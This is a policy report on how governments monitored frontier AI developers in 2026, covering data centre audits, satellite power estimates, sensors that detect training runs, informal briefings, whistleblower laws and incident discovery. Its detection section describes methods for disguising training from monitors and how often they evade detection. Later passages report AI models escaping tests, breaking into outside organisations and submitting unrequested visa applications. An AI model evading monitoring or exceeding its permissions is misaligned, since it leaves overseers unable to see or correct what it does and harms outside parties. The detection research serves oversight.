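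Texas shows how hard it is to tell which planned data centres will be built. By August 2026 the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had more than 1,800 projects asking for connections. Their combined demand was 474 gigawatts, about 90 per cent of it from data centres. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) put the grid's record peak, set in July, at 91 gigawatts. A developer can request connections at several places and build at only one, and many never build at all. The chair of the state's utility commission said in June, "A lot of that load will not actually come here."

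On 3 August Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the grid, and ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, paused approvals for new data centres of 75 megawatts or more to start drawing power. Owners must disclose their expected power and water use, any on-site generation, tax incentives, and who owns and controls the project, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Texas has more large AI data centres in Epoch's records than any other state, yet its government evidently did not have this information in a form it trusted.

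ERCOT's sorting of projects in September suggests how unreliable the queue had been. It placed 204 projects, with 66.4 gigawatts of demand, in the top tier of its first group study and 158 projects, with 127.9 gigawatts, in a second tier. It left 373 projects out of the study, and these had asked for 302.2 gigawatts, about three-fifths of the total. *Texas Large Loads*, in The National Law Review, gives these figures and found no sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the pause. The audit reports are due on 10 December. Officials said in August that the pause could also affect ERCOT's long-term demand forecast (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

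Even a complete audit may not cover about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region or sites that generate all their own power. The required disclosures, as lawyers have summarised them, do not include which AI company will rent the building, what chips it will hold or whether anyone will train a model there.

### Satellite images and Epoch AI's estimates

Satellite images show what a company has actually built. AI chips produce so much heat that most large data centres need rows of cooling equipment outdoors, and Epoch AI uses this to estimate a site's power. It looks for cooling units, backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. It then measures the units and counts their fans, and applies a formula:

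IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, and the overhead accounts for heat from other equipment. Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

Epoch AI's satellite explorer gives three estimates of Colossus 2's power capacity in June 2026, with at least 830 megawatts based on a company filing, 850 based on the cooling equipment and 900 based on the turbines. By September Epoch's estimate was 946 megawatts, the largest of any AI data centre then operating. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) shows that by November a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses had overtaken it,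 with 1,037 megawatts. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

These estimates can help check a company's claims about itself. In January 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that Colossus 2 had only about 350 megawatts of cooling, although its owner had claimed a gigawatt.

Epoch says about 80 per cent of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so Colossus 2 probably has between about 680 and 1,320 megawatts. Some errors are larger, as when Epoch estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

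Epoch estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a dataset from 2025, covered only 10–20 per cent. An official who relied on Epoch's database might still miss half of the world's AI computing, especially at sites under 100 megawatts and outside the United States. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and presumably know more, but they do not publish what they find.

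### From a building to a training run

Once an official knows roughly how many chips a site has, it is easy to calculate how quickly the site could train a large model. Suppose it has 200,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips never reach their peak speed for long, because they wait for data and for one another. If a training run achieves 35 per cent of the peak, the site performs

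200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

At that speed, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 1.43 million seconds, or 16.5 days. The result depends heavily on utilisation, the share of peak speed that the run achieves:

| Utilisation | 10²⁵ FLOP (EU threshold) | 10²⁶ FLOP (California threshold) | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.9 days | 28.9 days | 289 days |
| 35% | 1.7 days | 16.5 days | 165 days |
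| 50% | 1.2 days | 11.6 days | 116 days |

Outsiders cannot see utilisation and may also miscount the chips. If their count is off by a factor of up to 1.4 in either direction, the time needed for 10²⁶ FLOP could be from 8 to 41 days. The estimate also depends on the type of arithmetic. Epoch rates Nvidia's H100 at nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second because it counts 8-bit arithmetic, which it believes most frontier training runs use. At that speed and 35 per cent utilisation, the run would take about eight days.

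An official can tell from the calculation that the site could pass California's threshold within weeks. The calculation cannot show whether anyone has used the site that way, because the same chips can also run models that answer customers' requests, which engineers call inference.

Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, about as many as in the example. SpaceXAI had used it to train its own models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take over all of its capacity to answer requests from Claude subscribers. Musk said his company had already moved training to Colossus 2, according to *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026). The building and its owner stayed the same, so satellite images would not have shown the change, which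 the public knows about because the companies announced it.

Agreements over who uses a data centre are often secret, and several companies may share one site. Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding-software company Cursor all use Colossus 2, so its 946 megawatts do not show how large a training run any one of them could carry out.

### Telling training from serving customers

During training, thousands of chips compute at the same time, then pause to exchange results before the next step. This cycle takes about a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with it. Serving customers produces a less regular pattern because their requests arrive at irregular times. Researchers have tried to use this difference to tell training from serving without seeing the model or its data.

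*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that a customer who rents many chips linked by a very fast network is much more likely to be planning a large training run, and that cloud providers can see such rentals in their billing data. But the providers hold this data, not governments, and a developer that trains in its own data centre creates no cloud billing records.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest disguised workloads. The method also assumes that nobody has tampered with the readings, so it is better suited to a cloud company checking on a customer than to a government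 checking on a developer that controls its own machines.

A sensor outside the chip avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy. They then tried to disguise training as inference. The best disguise mixed small updates to part of a model with ordinary requests, and the detector caught it between 48 and 88 per cent of the time. An extra check for a brief dip in power raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. All the tests used a single chip of one type, and a regulator would need physical access to the hardware and probably staff on site.

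*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a similar sensor that first learned the pattern of work the operator had declared and then looked for anything different. The sensor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, one monitored chip would produce about 1,000 false alarms a year. A worse weakness is that if the operator secretly trains a model while the sensor is learning what normal work looks like, the sensor may later miss training without anyone noticing.

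A government would find it much easier to install one meter for a whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that such a meter, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, could detect at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so a utility meter that records consumption every 15 minutes would miss the power cycle of training.

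Of the eight hiding methods tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step often evaded the detector. Even then, the detector caught at least 87 per cent of runs over a full day. In small-scale experiments, this method also required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to train an equally good model.

Those results are strong, but they rest on simulated power data because real figures from large data centres are proprietary. Other work that repeats at a regular pace, such as processing requests in large batches, can look like training. An operator could also install batteries to even out the power drawn through the meter, and would have an innocent reason to do so because large swings in demand cause problems for the grid. It is also hard to distinguish a permitted small run from a forbidden large one using meter readings.

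Another possibility is to monitor the traffic between chips, which constantly exchange results during training. Kimpson and colleagues mention network taps but point out that using them means trusting hardware the operator controls.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as the two become more alike. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning, for example, is inference, because the model attempts many tasks before each update.

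No government appears to have installed any of these sensors at a frontier developer's data centre. If one did, it would still have trouble detecting internal deployment, because thousands of copies of an unreleased model doing research for their developer would draw power in much the same way as a chatbot answering the public.

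## Meetings, contracts and other informal contacts

Satellite images and power meters cannot show what a developer is doing with its chips, but the developer's staff can explain it. They often talk to officials in hearings, private meetings and contract negotiations. No law sets out what most of these conversations must cover, so the company can usually choose the subjects. A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1001, makes it a crime to knowingly lie to federal officials about something material, even in a voluntary meeting. Leaving something out is usually not a crime unless another law requires the company to disclose it.

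### Briefings by executives

How much an executive reveals depends on who is listening. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. China and Russia sit on the Council, so the two men probably did not give details of unreleased models or their companies' security. Diplomats from countries with no frontier developer may still have learned something from hearing about the risks directly from them. The Council publishes a word-for-word record of its open meetings.

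A congressional committee can learn more, because it can question witnesses under oath, subpoena those who refuse to come and keep a transcript. When Nvidia's Jensen Huang testified about Megaspeed on 1 December, members could compare his sworn answers with what he had said in public. In September 2023, by contrast, senators heard Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives at a forum closed to the press. The executives could speak more freely there, but outsiders cannot check what they said against what their companies did later.

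The King's summit at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026 left even less of a record. *AI Round-Up* (2026), a newsletter from the London law firm Fladgate, describes it as a private gathering on the risks of frontier AI. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, attended along with senior leaders from the companies. A minister there could ask why a company had withheld a model, or find out how worried its leaders really were, but nobody has said publicly whether Narayan did. British departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, but these give at most the subject of each meeting, and the Freedom of Information Act does not cover the Royal Household. Earlier that month Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it, so good personal contacts had not secured access to the model.

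### The Super Intelligence Force

Much of this contact in Washington now runs through the Super Intelligence Force. President Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 and chose Jay Clayton to lead it, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton coordinates the US intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence and once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator.

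His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members. Former AI adviser David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

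The public knows the Force's charter mainly through press reports. The Force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from overregulation. It must also consider whether the law should require developers to report security breaches to the government. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the 120 days as starting when the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which would make the report due on 12 February 2027. If they started with Trump's announcement, it is due on 1 February.

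When Trump announced the Force, he gave no indication of what authority it would have, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* points out. Clayton instead wants a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies, which he says would keep the government informed at each step without holding developers back (MeriTalk, 2026).

Some members of the Force can compel answers in their other jobs. The FTC can order a company to answer questions about its business, and the Justice Department can issue subpoenas. The department also has its own AI task force, which includes the FBI and is the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), this task force can ask prosecutors to notify it when they seek to open an investigation involving AI. Some of what prosecutors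 find could reach Clayton, although secrecy rules limit the sharing of grand-jury evidence. Executives may be less candid with a group whose leaders include the head of an agency that can sue them.

Clayton said the government had "immediately" told Anthropic to help those affected after the company's agents submitted incomplete visa applications to the State Department. So he can reach the company quickly. But the Force's leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", which suggests that companies had not always notified them promptly.

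On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed the White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) relays a White House statement, which mostly lists dates for carrying out the accord but also says that both sides "reiterated the government's assessment" that the companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. Officials must have known enough about the discoveries to assess them, but the statement does not say whether the companies had shown them anything unpublished.

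Access to the Force is also a form of influence. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, have encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Michael worry that it could slow development or reduce competition. Michael is in charge of designing the system developers will use to warn the government about problems. A company that wanted little scrutiny would presumably rather talk to him than to Bessent.

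The Force reports to Trump and Wiles, so its papers are probably presidential records. If they are, nobody can request them under the Freedom of Information Act until at least five years after Trump leaves office. The public may learn more about a study of AI risks that the Force has commissioned from the president's council of science advisers, because federal law generally requires the council to meet in public.

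### Contracts and cleared staff

Officials have more control over what they learn from a contract, because the government writes many of its terms. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI tools for national security. An agency that uses a model every day learns how often it fails, how quickly the company fixes faults, and how the company protects the computers that serve the government.

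Some contract terms impose small reporting duties. Standard Pentagon contracts require a company to report, within 72 hours, a cyberattack on systems holding protected defence information. A company with a facility clearance, which lets it work with classified material, must disclose foreign ownership and influence. But the Pentagon can negotiate different terms for prototype projects, so outsiders cannot assume that every developer has accepted these duties.

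Governments learn much less about research from contracts. An agency may have a copy of a model on a classified network, cut off from the developer's systems. Its staff would know that copy well but could not see the next model being trained or how the company's researchers were using it. The government keeps contract files but withholds classified contracts and the trade secrets in the others.

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 tells the FBI and Clayton's office to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies (DiMolfetta, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). The CIA has opened an Office of Corporate Partnerships as a single point of contact for industry. The office has already dealt with Google, Amazon, Dell and SpaceX, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026). Neither the memorandum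 nor the new office shows what the agencies have learned.

The NSA has been more open about its aims. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency was talking to developers to gain "access to all the models" on the market, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). He did not name the companies or confirm that any had given the NSA an unreleased model. "Access" could mean an account on the company's own service or a copy running on government computers. A copy would let the NSA test a model without the developer seeing the agency's questions.

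Companies that do classified work also need employees with security clearances. A clearance mainly helps the government share information with the company. An official can tell a cleared engineer that a foreign service is trying to steal the company's weights, and can then ask much more specific questions about how the company stores them. The engineer still owes the company confidentiality and may need its permission to answer. Developers do not appear to publish how many cleared employees they have, and any notes of these conversations are probably classified.

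### People who move between labs and government

Some people work for an AI company and the government at the same time. In June 2025 the US Army made Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve so that they could advise it on technology. The Army announced the appointments, but there is no public record of what the two men have told officers about their companies.

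Former officials also sit on company boards. Paul Nakasone, who ran the NSA until early 2024, joined OpenAI's board a few months later and became a member of its safety and security committee. He probably knows a good deal about the company's risks, but directors owe a duty of loyalty to the company and must not pass its secrets to former colleagues. OpenAI therefore probably learns more about the government from his appointment than the government learns about OpenAI. Officials do gain someone they know and can call without anyone having to record the conversation.

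Officials probably learn most when people move from labs into government. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Someone with that background knows which logs a developer is likely to keep and who can start a training run, and is harder to deflect with a vague answer. But former employees are usually still bound by confidentiality agreements, and their knowledge quickly goes out of date. An engineer who left OpenAI in early 2025 would know nothing first-hand about the training of Astra.

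These moves can also cause mistrust. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), later joined Anthropic. In April 2026, the White House forced out a new CAISI director who had come from Anthropic. Conflict-of-interest rules address part of the problem and occasionally leave a public record. When former prime minister Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025, a British committee published its advice that he should not lobby the government on their behalf.

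### What intelligence agencies may collect at home

Clayton's two jobs raise the question of whether the agencies he coordinates spy on American AI companies. There is no public evidence that they do, but such work would be secret, so the legal limits are a better guide than the lack of evidence.

- The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally requires a court order for electronic surveillance inside the United States for intelligence purposes. The government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which an ordinary American company is not.
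- The National Security Act denies the CIA police powers, subpoenas and any internal security function.
- Executive Order 12333, which has governed intelligence work since 1981, treats a company incorporated in the United States as a "United States person" unless a foreign government directs and controls it. Agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence in the country in order to learn about such a company's domestic activities.

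Executive Order 12333 also restricts agencies from secretly placing people in American organisations, and forbids them to ask anyone else to do what it prohibits, so an agency could not lawfully get around the rules by asking an allied service to spy on OpenAI. But the order lets agencies collect information with the consent of the person or company concerned. If a developer chooses to tell Clayton about its next training run, he can use the information. This may be part of why a voluntary dialogue appeals to an intelligence chief.

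Within these limits, the FBI may still investigate a suspected spy inside a company, and can learn a lot about the company while doing so. In October 2026 prosecutors accused an OpenAI software engineer of hiding a recording device in one of its offices, an allegation that is unproven. According to the court complaint, the company often used the room for confidential meetings on subjects including product plans and dealings with the government (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage*). Investigators presumably learned more about those meetings than they put in the complaint, but there is no public evidence that they passed this information to officials who work on AI policy.

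American agencies may also learn about a domestic company by spying on a foreign intelligence service that has stolen from it. The restrictions in Executive Order 12333 are less secure than those in the two statutes, because a president can amend an executive order without Congress.

These protections don't cover a Chinese company operating in China. American agencies are therefore freer to collect information about DeepSeek's unreleased models than about Anthropic's, though how much they know about either is secret.

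### Whether conversation tells officials more than reports

Informal contact is most useful where companies report little formally, as in the United States, where an official who wants to know about a planned training run has to ask. Conversations can also cover matters that legal definitions leave out. In Europe, the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI about the RubyGems incident, although the company had filed no formal report. Executives may also say things in private that their lawyers would not let them put in a document the state could use against them.

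The weakness of informal contacts is that the company decides what to discuss. When the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered reportedly proved insufficient, the EU's AI Office could send formal requests. Britain had no such power when Anthropic left UK AISI out of the testing of Mythos 5.1.

Conversations are also hard to compare. An official who reads a company's filings every quarter can notice that a risk has disappeared from the latest one and ask why, but nobody can do that with a series of phone calls to different people. Officials may overlook companies they do not talk to, and neither Microsoft nor Amazon is among the six signatories of the White House accord. Officials who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to press it, though this is hard to prove from outside.

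American officials probably learn more about developers' plans from talking with the companies than from any report, but they have little means of knowing what they were not told. Clayton has pointed to financial regulation as a model, in which the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission worked with the industry on ways to manage risk. Federal Reserve examiners talk to the largest banks all the time, but they also have a legal right to inspect the banks' records, so a bank gains little by hiding something that an examiner may find anyway. No official in Washington has a similar right at a frontier developer.

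These contacts can also end without anyone repealing a law. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reported that the White House had set up the task force for a 120-day term. Unless Trump extends it, developers and officials may have to start again with a different office in February 2027.

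## Employees and former employees as sources

When officials rely on meetings with a developer, the company decides who speaks and what they discuss. Its employees can raise subjects the company would rather avoid and tell officials which documents to ask for. Laws in California and the EU protect some employees who do this, and Congress is considering a federal law.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | Which officials they may tell |
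|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "Covered" employees, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | California's Attorney General or a federal authority |
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | A suspected breach of any law, including SB 53 | Any government or law enforcement agency |
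| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and others | A breach of the AI Act, among other EU laws | National authorities or EU bodies |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, a security weakness, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Congress or the Justice Department |

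### What SB 53 offers staff

Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) reproduces SB 53's section on employees. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for a report of the kind in the table, or use a contract to prevent such a report. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge deciding whether to grant temporary relief must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence.

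*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, puts the fine for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with a cap of $1 million for other breaches of the act. For a company with revenue above $500 million, the threat of a lawsuit probably matters more than the fine.

Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter, except for any officer or director whom the report accuses. Government officials see none of this unless the employee also reports outside the company. An employee may use the channel in good faith but can sue over retaliation only with "reasonable cause" to believe the report, so someone who acts on a hunch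 and whose name becomes known may have no claim under this section.

Employees' protection may also depend on which office they report to. SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include Cal OES, so a covered employee who used the Cal OES incident portal to warn of a danger might have no protection if no rule had been broken. The Attorney General has a hotline for such reports and, from 1 January 2027, must produce a yearly anonymised summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed (Counsel Stack has the text).

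### Whether the late amendments left most workers unprotected

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed the group of employees eligible for protection. The act does not say which jobs count as "responsible" for the risk of incidents. LawAI thinks the phrase could cover anyone with information security duties, or only the part of the safety team that works on catastrophic risk, and that a court may have to decide.

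LawAI answers the criticism by arguing that every employee can report a breach of SB 53. The general whistleblower law already protected reports of illegal conduct, and SB 53 expressly preserves that protection. Since the act makes it illegal for a large developer to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, violate its own safety framework or hide a critical safety incident, any employee can now report such violations to the government.

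Suppose a developer lets a new model change its training systems without human review, and a safety team member, a pretraining engineer and a contractor who tests models all find out. If the company's published framework promises human review, the company has broken SB 53, and both employees are protected if they report it. If the framework doesn't promise human review, only the safety team member is clearly protected, and only if they have reasonable cause to believe there is a danger that meets the act's threshold for catastrophic risk. The contractor isn't protected in either case, unless a court treats a long-term contractor as an employee. This omission is serious because developers often hire contractors to attack and evaluate their models.

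Most workers have some protection, but it is limited. Developers write their own frameworks, so ordinary staff can safely report less at companies that promise less.

Some employees could not be sure the act applied to their employer. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. The list is probably longer now.

### The EU's rules

The EU adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019, and member states put it into national law. Since August 2026, the AI Act has extended the directive to reports about breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors and, unlike SB 53, relatives who might face retaliation for a report. LawAI considers the coverage of relatives important in the San Francisco area, where both spouses often work in AI.

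A person who reports through the official channels must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The authority must normally acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months. An employer cannot use a confidentiality clause against someone who reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. The directive also protects people who go to the press in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the public faces imminent danger. The AI Office has had an online tool for anonymous reports since November 2025.

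Anyone can use that tool, including an engineer in San Francisco, but protection against dismissal comes from the laws of EU member states, which an American court would probably not apply to an American employment contract. The directive also concerns breaches of EU law. If the narrow reading of the AI Act is right, a company that keeps a model for its own research does not break the law by not telling the Commission, so an employee who reveals the model's existence is not reporting a breach.

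### The federal bill

No federal law specifically protects private-sector employees who warn of a danger from AI. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers government workers, and other federal laws mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. In July, an OpenAI model broke out of a test. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) conclude in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that it is unclear whether current law would protect an employee who had foreseen that this might happen and warned a government body.

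On 15 May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill to change this, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). Its standard of "substantial and specific" danger has no minimum number of deaths, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it. A worker who suffered retaliation could win back the job and double the lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a summary of the bill. The bill would also bar companies from forcing such disputes into private arbitration.

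In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly the same text in an amendment to the yearly defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which skips a recorded vote if no senator objects. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Grassley would have to reintroduce the bill if it has not passed by then.

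According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), a House package with its own whistleblower protections could replace state laws on frontier safety for three years. It is not clear whether it would replace SB 53's section on employees, which is part of California's Labor Code.

### What staff have disclosed so far

The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's contracts gave officials the clearest new facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left the company that year, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Regulators could check these claims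 by obtaining and reading the agreements. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures.

Kokotajlo was also one of 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed an open letter that June, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter stated facts about the companies' confidentiality terms and gave the signers' opinion of the risks.

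Most of what insiders disclosed in 2026 was opinion. *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (Washenko, 2026) reports that a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed the July "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government for regulation. Officials learned from the letter how many insiders wanted regulation.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives", in a post that drew more than 115 million views. But he told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals (Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). The closest he came to reporting a new fact was saying that executives and senior researchers who sound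 measured in the press express fear privately. He named none of them in the passages quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, so an official would have to ask him who they were.

A reply from inside the company may have been more informative. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, said publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. He presumably meant one for keeping much more capable systems under control. This is still a judgement, but it comes from the person whose job is to have such a plan.

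Opinions can still lead officials to look for facts. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reported that Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of the Hugging Face attack also covers allegations about the risks of AI, which mounted after Coxon spoke out.

On 5 October the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risk with witnesses from the labs and recently departed employees. KSAT, a Texas television station, reported that insiders voiced "alarms", which suggests they offered opinions more than new facts. The council has no role under the state's RAISE Act.

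Four days earlier, The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. The company did not identify the organisation or the information, so outsiders cannot judge whether the researchers exposed something that officials needed to know. There is no public sign that officials received the information. SB 53 probably wouldn't have helped the researchers, because its list of recipients does not include outside organisations, even if their staff would understand a technical warning better than a state prosecutor would.

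*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats later asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers. They could only ask, because their party was in the minority. Lau and colleagues note that Democrats will have majorities in both chambers from January 2027. Their committee chairs can then subpoena former employees, and a confidentiality agreement does not excuse a witness from answering a congressional subpoena.

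### What insiders can reveal and what stops them

Employees can tell officials what a company intends. If a developer decides to keep its best model for itself, satellite images will not show the decision, and the company may not have to report it. The people who work on the model know that it exists, what it is for and who may use it. The debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI about reserving models for internal use became public in November because employees talked to a journalist. Staff can also report things that leave little trace in documents, such as a manager cutting a test short to meet a release date.

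Insiders may be the only witnesses if a few people at the top of a company use a model for their own ends. SB 53 handles this case badly because, as LawAI points out, its definition of catastrophic risk does not cover a cyberattack, murder or theft that a person directs a model to carry out. An employee who saw an executive planning one would have to rely on general whistleblower law and show that they suspected a crime.

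Few employees, however, know everything their company is doing. Companies restrict access to sensitive projects to guard against spies and leaks, so an engineer may know one component and only rumours about the rest. Secrecy also makes a source easier to find, since a tip about a project known to 12 people must have come from one of them. Employees also can't report what nobody at the company has noticed. FedScoop describes a letter in which lawmakers noted that OpenAI did not know for about a week that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

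Money keeps people quiet even when no contract forbids criticism. Much of an employee's wealth may be in shares of a private company, which employees can often sell only when the company allows it. Anthropic's staff wait six months for their first shares, and Coxon left after four, so he had no Anthropic shares to lose, but he also had little time to see how the company worked. People with years of knowledge usually have much more money at stake.

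Senator Chuck Grassley argues that severance and non-disclosure agreements deter disclosures to the government, including Congress (Grassley's office, *Support grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). The law already limits such agreements. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has protected anyone who confidentially gives a trade secret to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. That protection does not cover warnings about something dangerous but legal, and an engineer without a lawyer may not know which warnings are covered.

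An official who receives a tip also needs a way to check it. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from the company, which makes even a vague tip useful. LawAI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" but wrote that lawmakers had no meaningful insight into what unreleased models could do.

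Potential witnesses may also become fewer as models take over work such as supervising training. If five people oversee work that once took a hundred, only five can warn an official about it, and the company could easily work out who did.

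## How governments found out about the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI models broke into outside companies, used government websites in ways nobody had asked for, and escaped test environments. Officials learned of most of these incidents from the company whose model was responsible, and in several cases that company had taken more than two months to notice.

The table lists the best-documented incidents in the order in which they began. "Unclear" means that no firm date appears to be public.

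| Incident | Happened | Company learned | Government learned | Public learned | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models break into three organisations during tests | From April | 24 July | Before 30 July, according to EU officials | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | 11 May to 2 July | Unclear | Unclear; OpenAI reported it to the EU | By September | Unclear |
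| Google containment failure | May | Unclear | Unclear | September | Unclear |
| Anthropic model submits US visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
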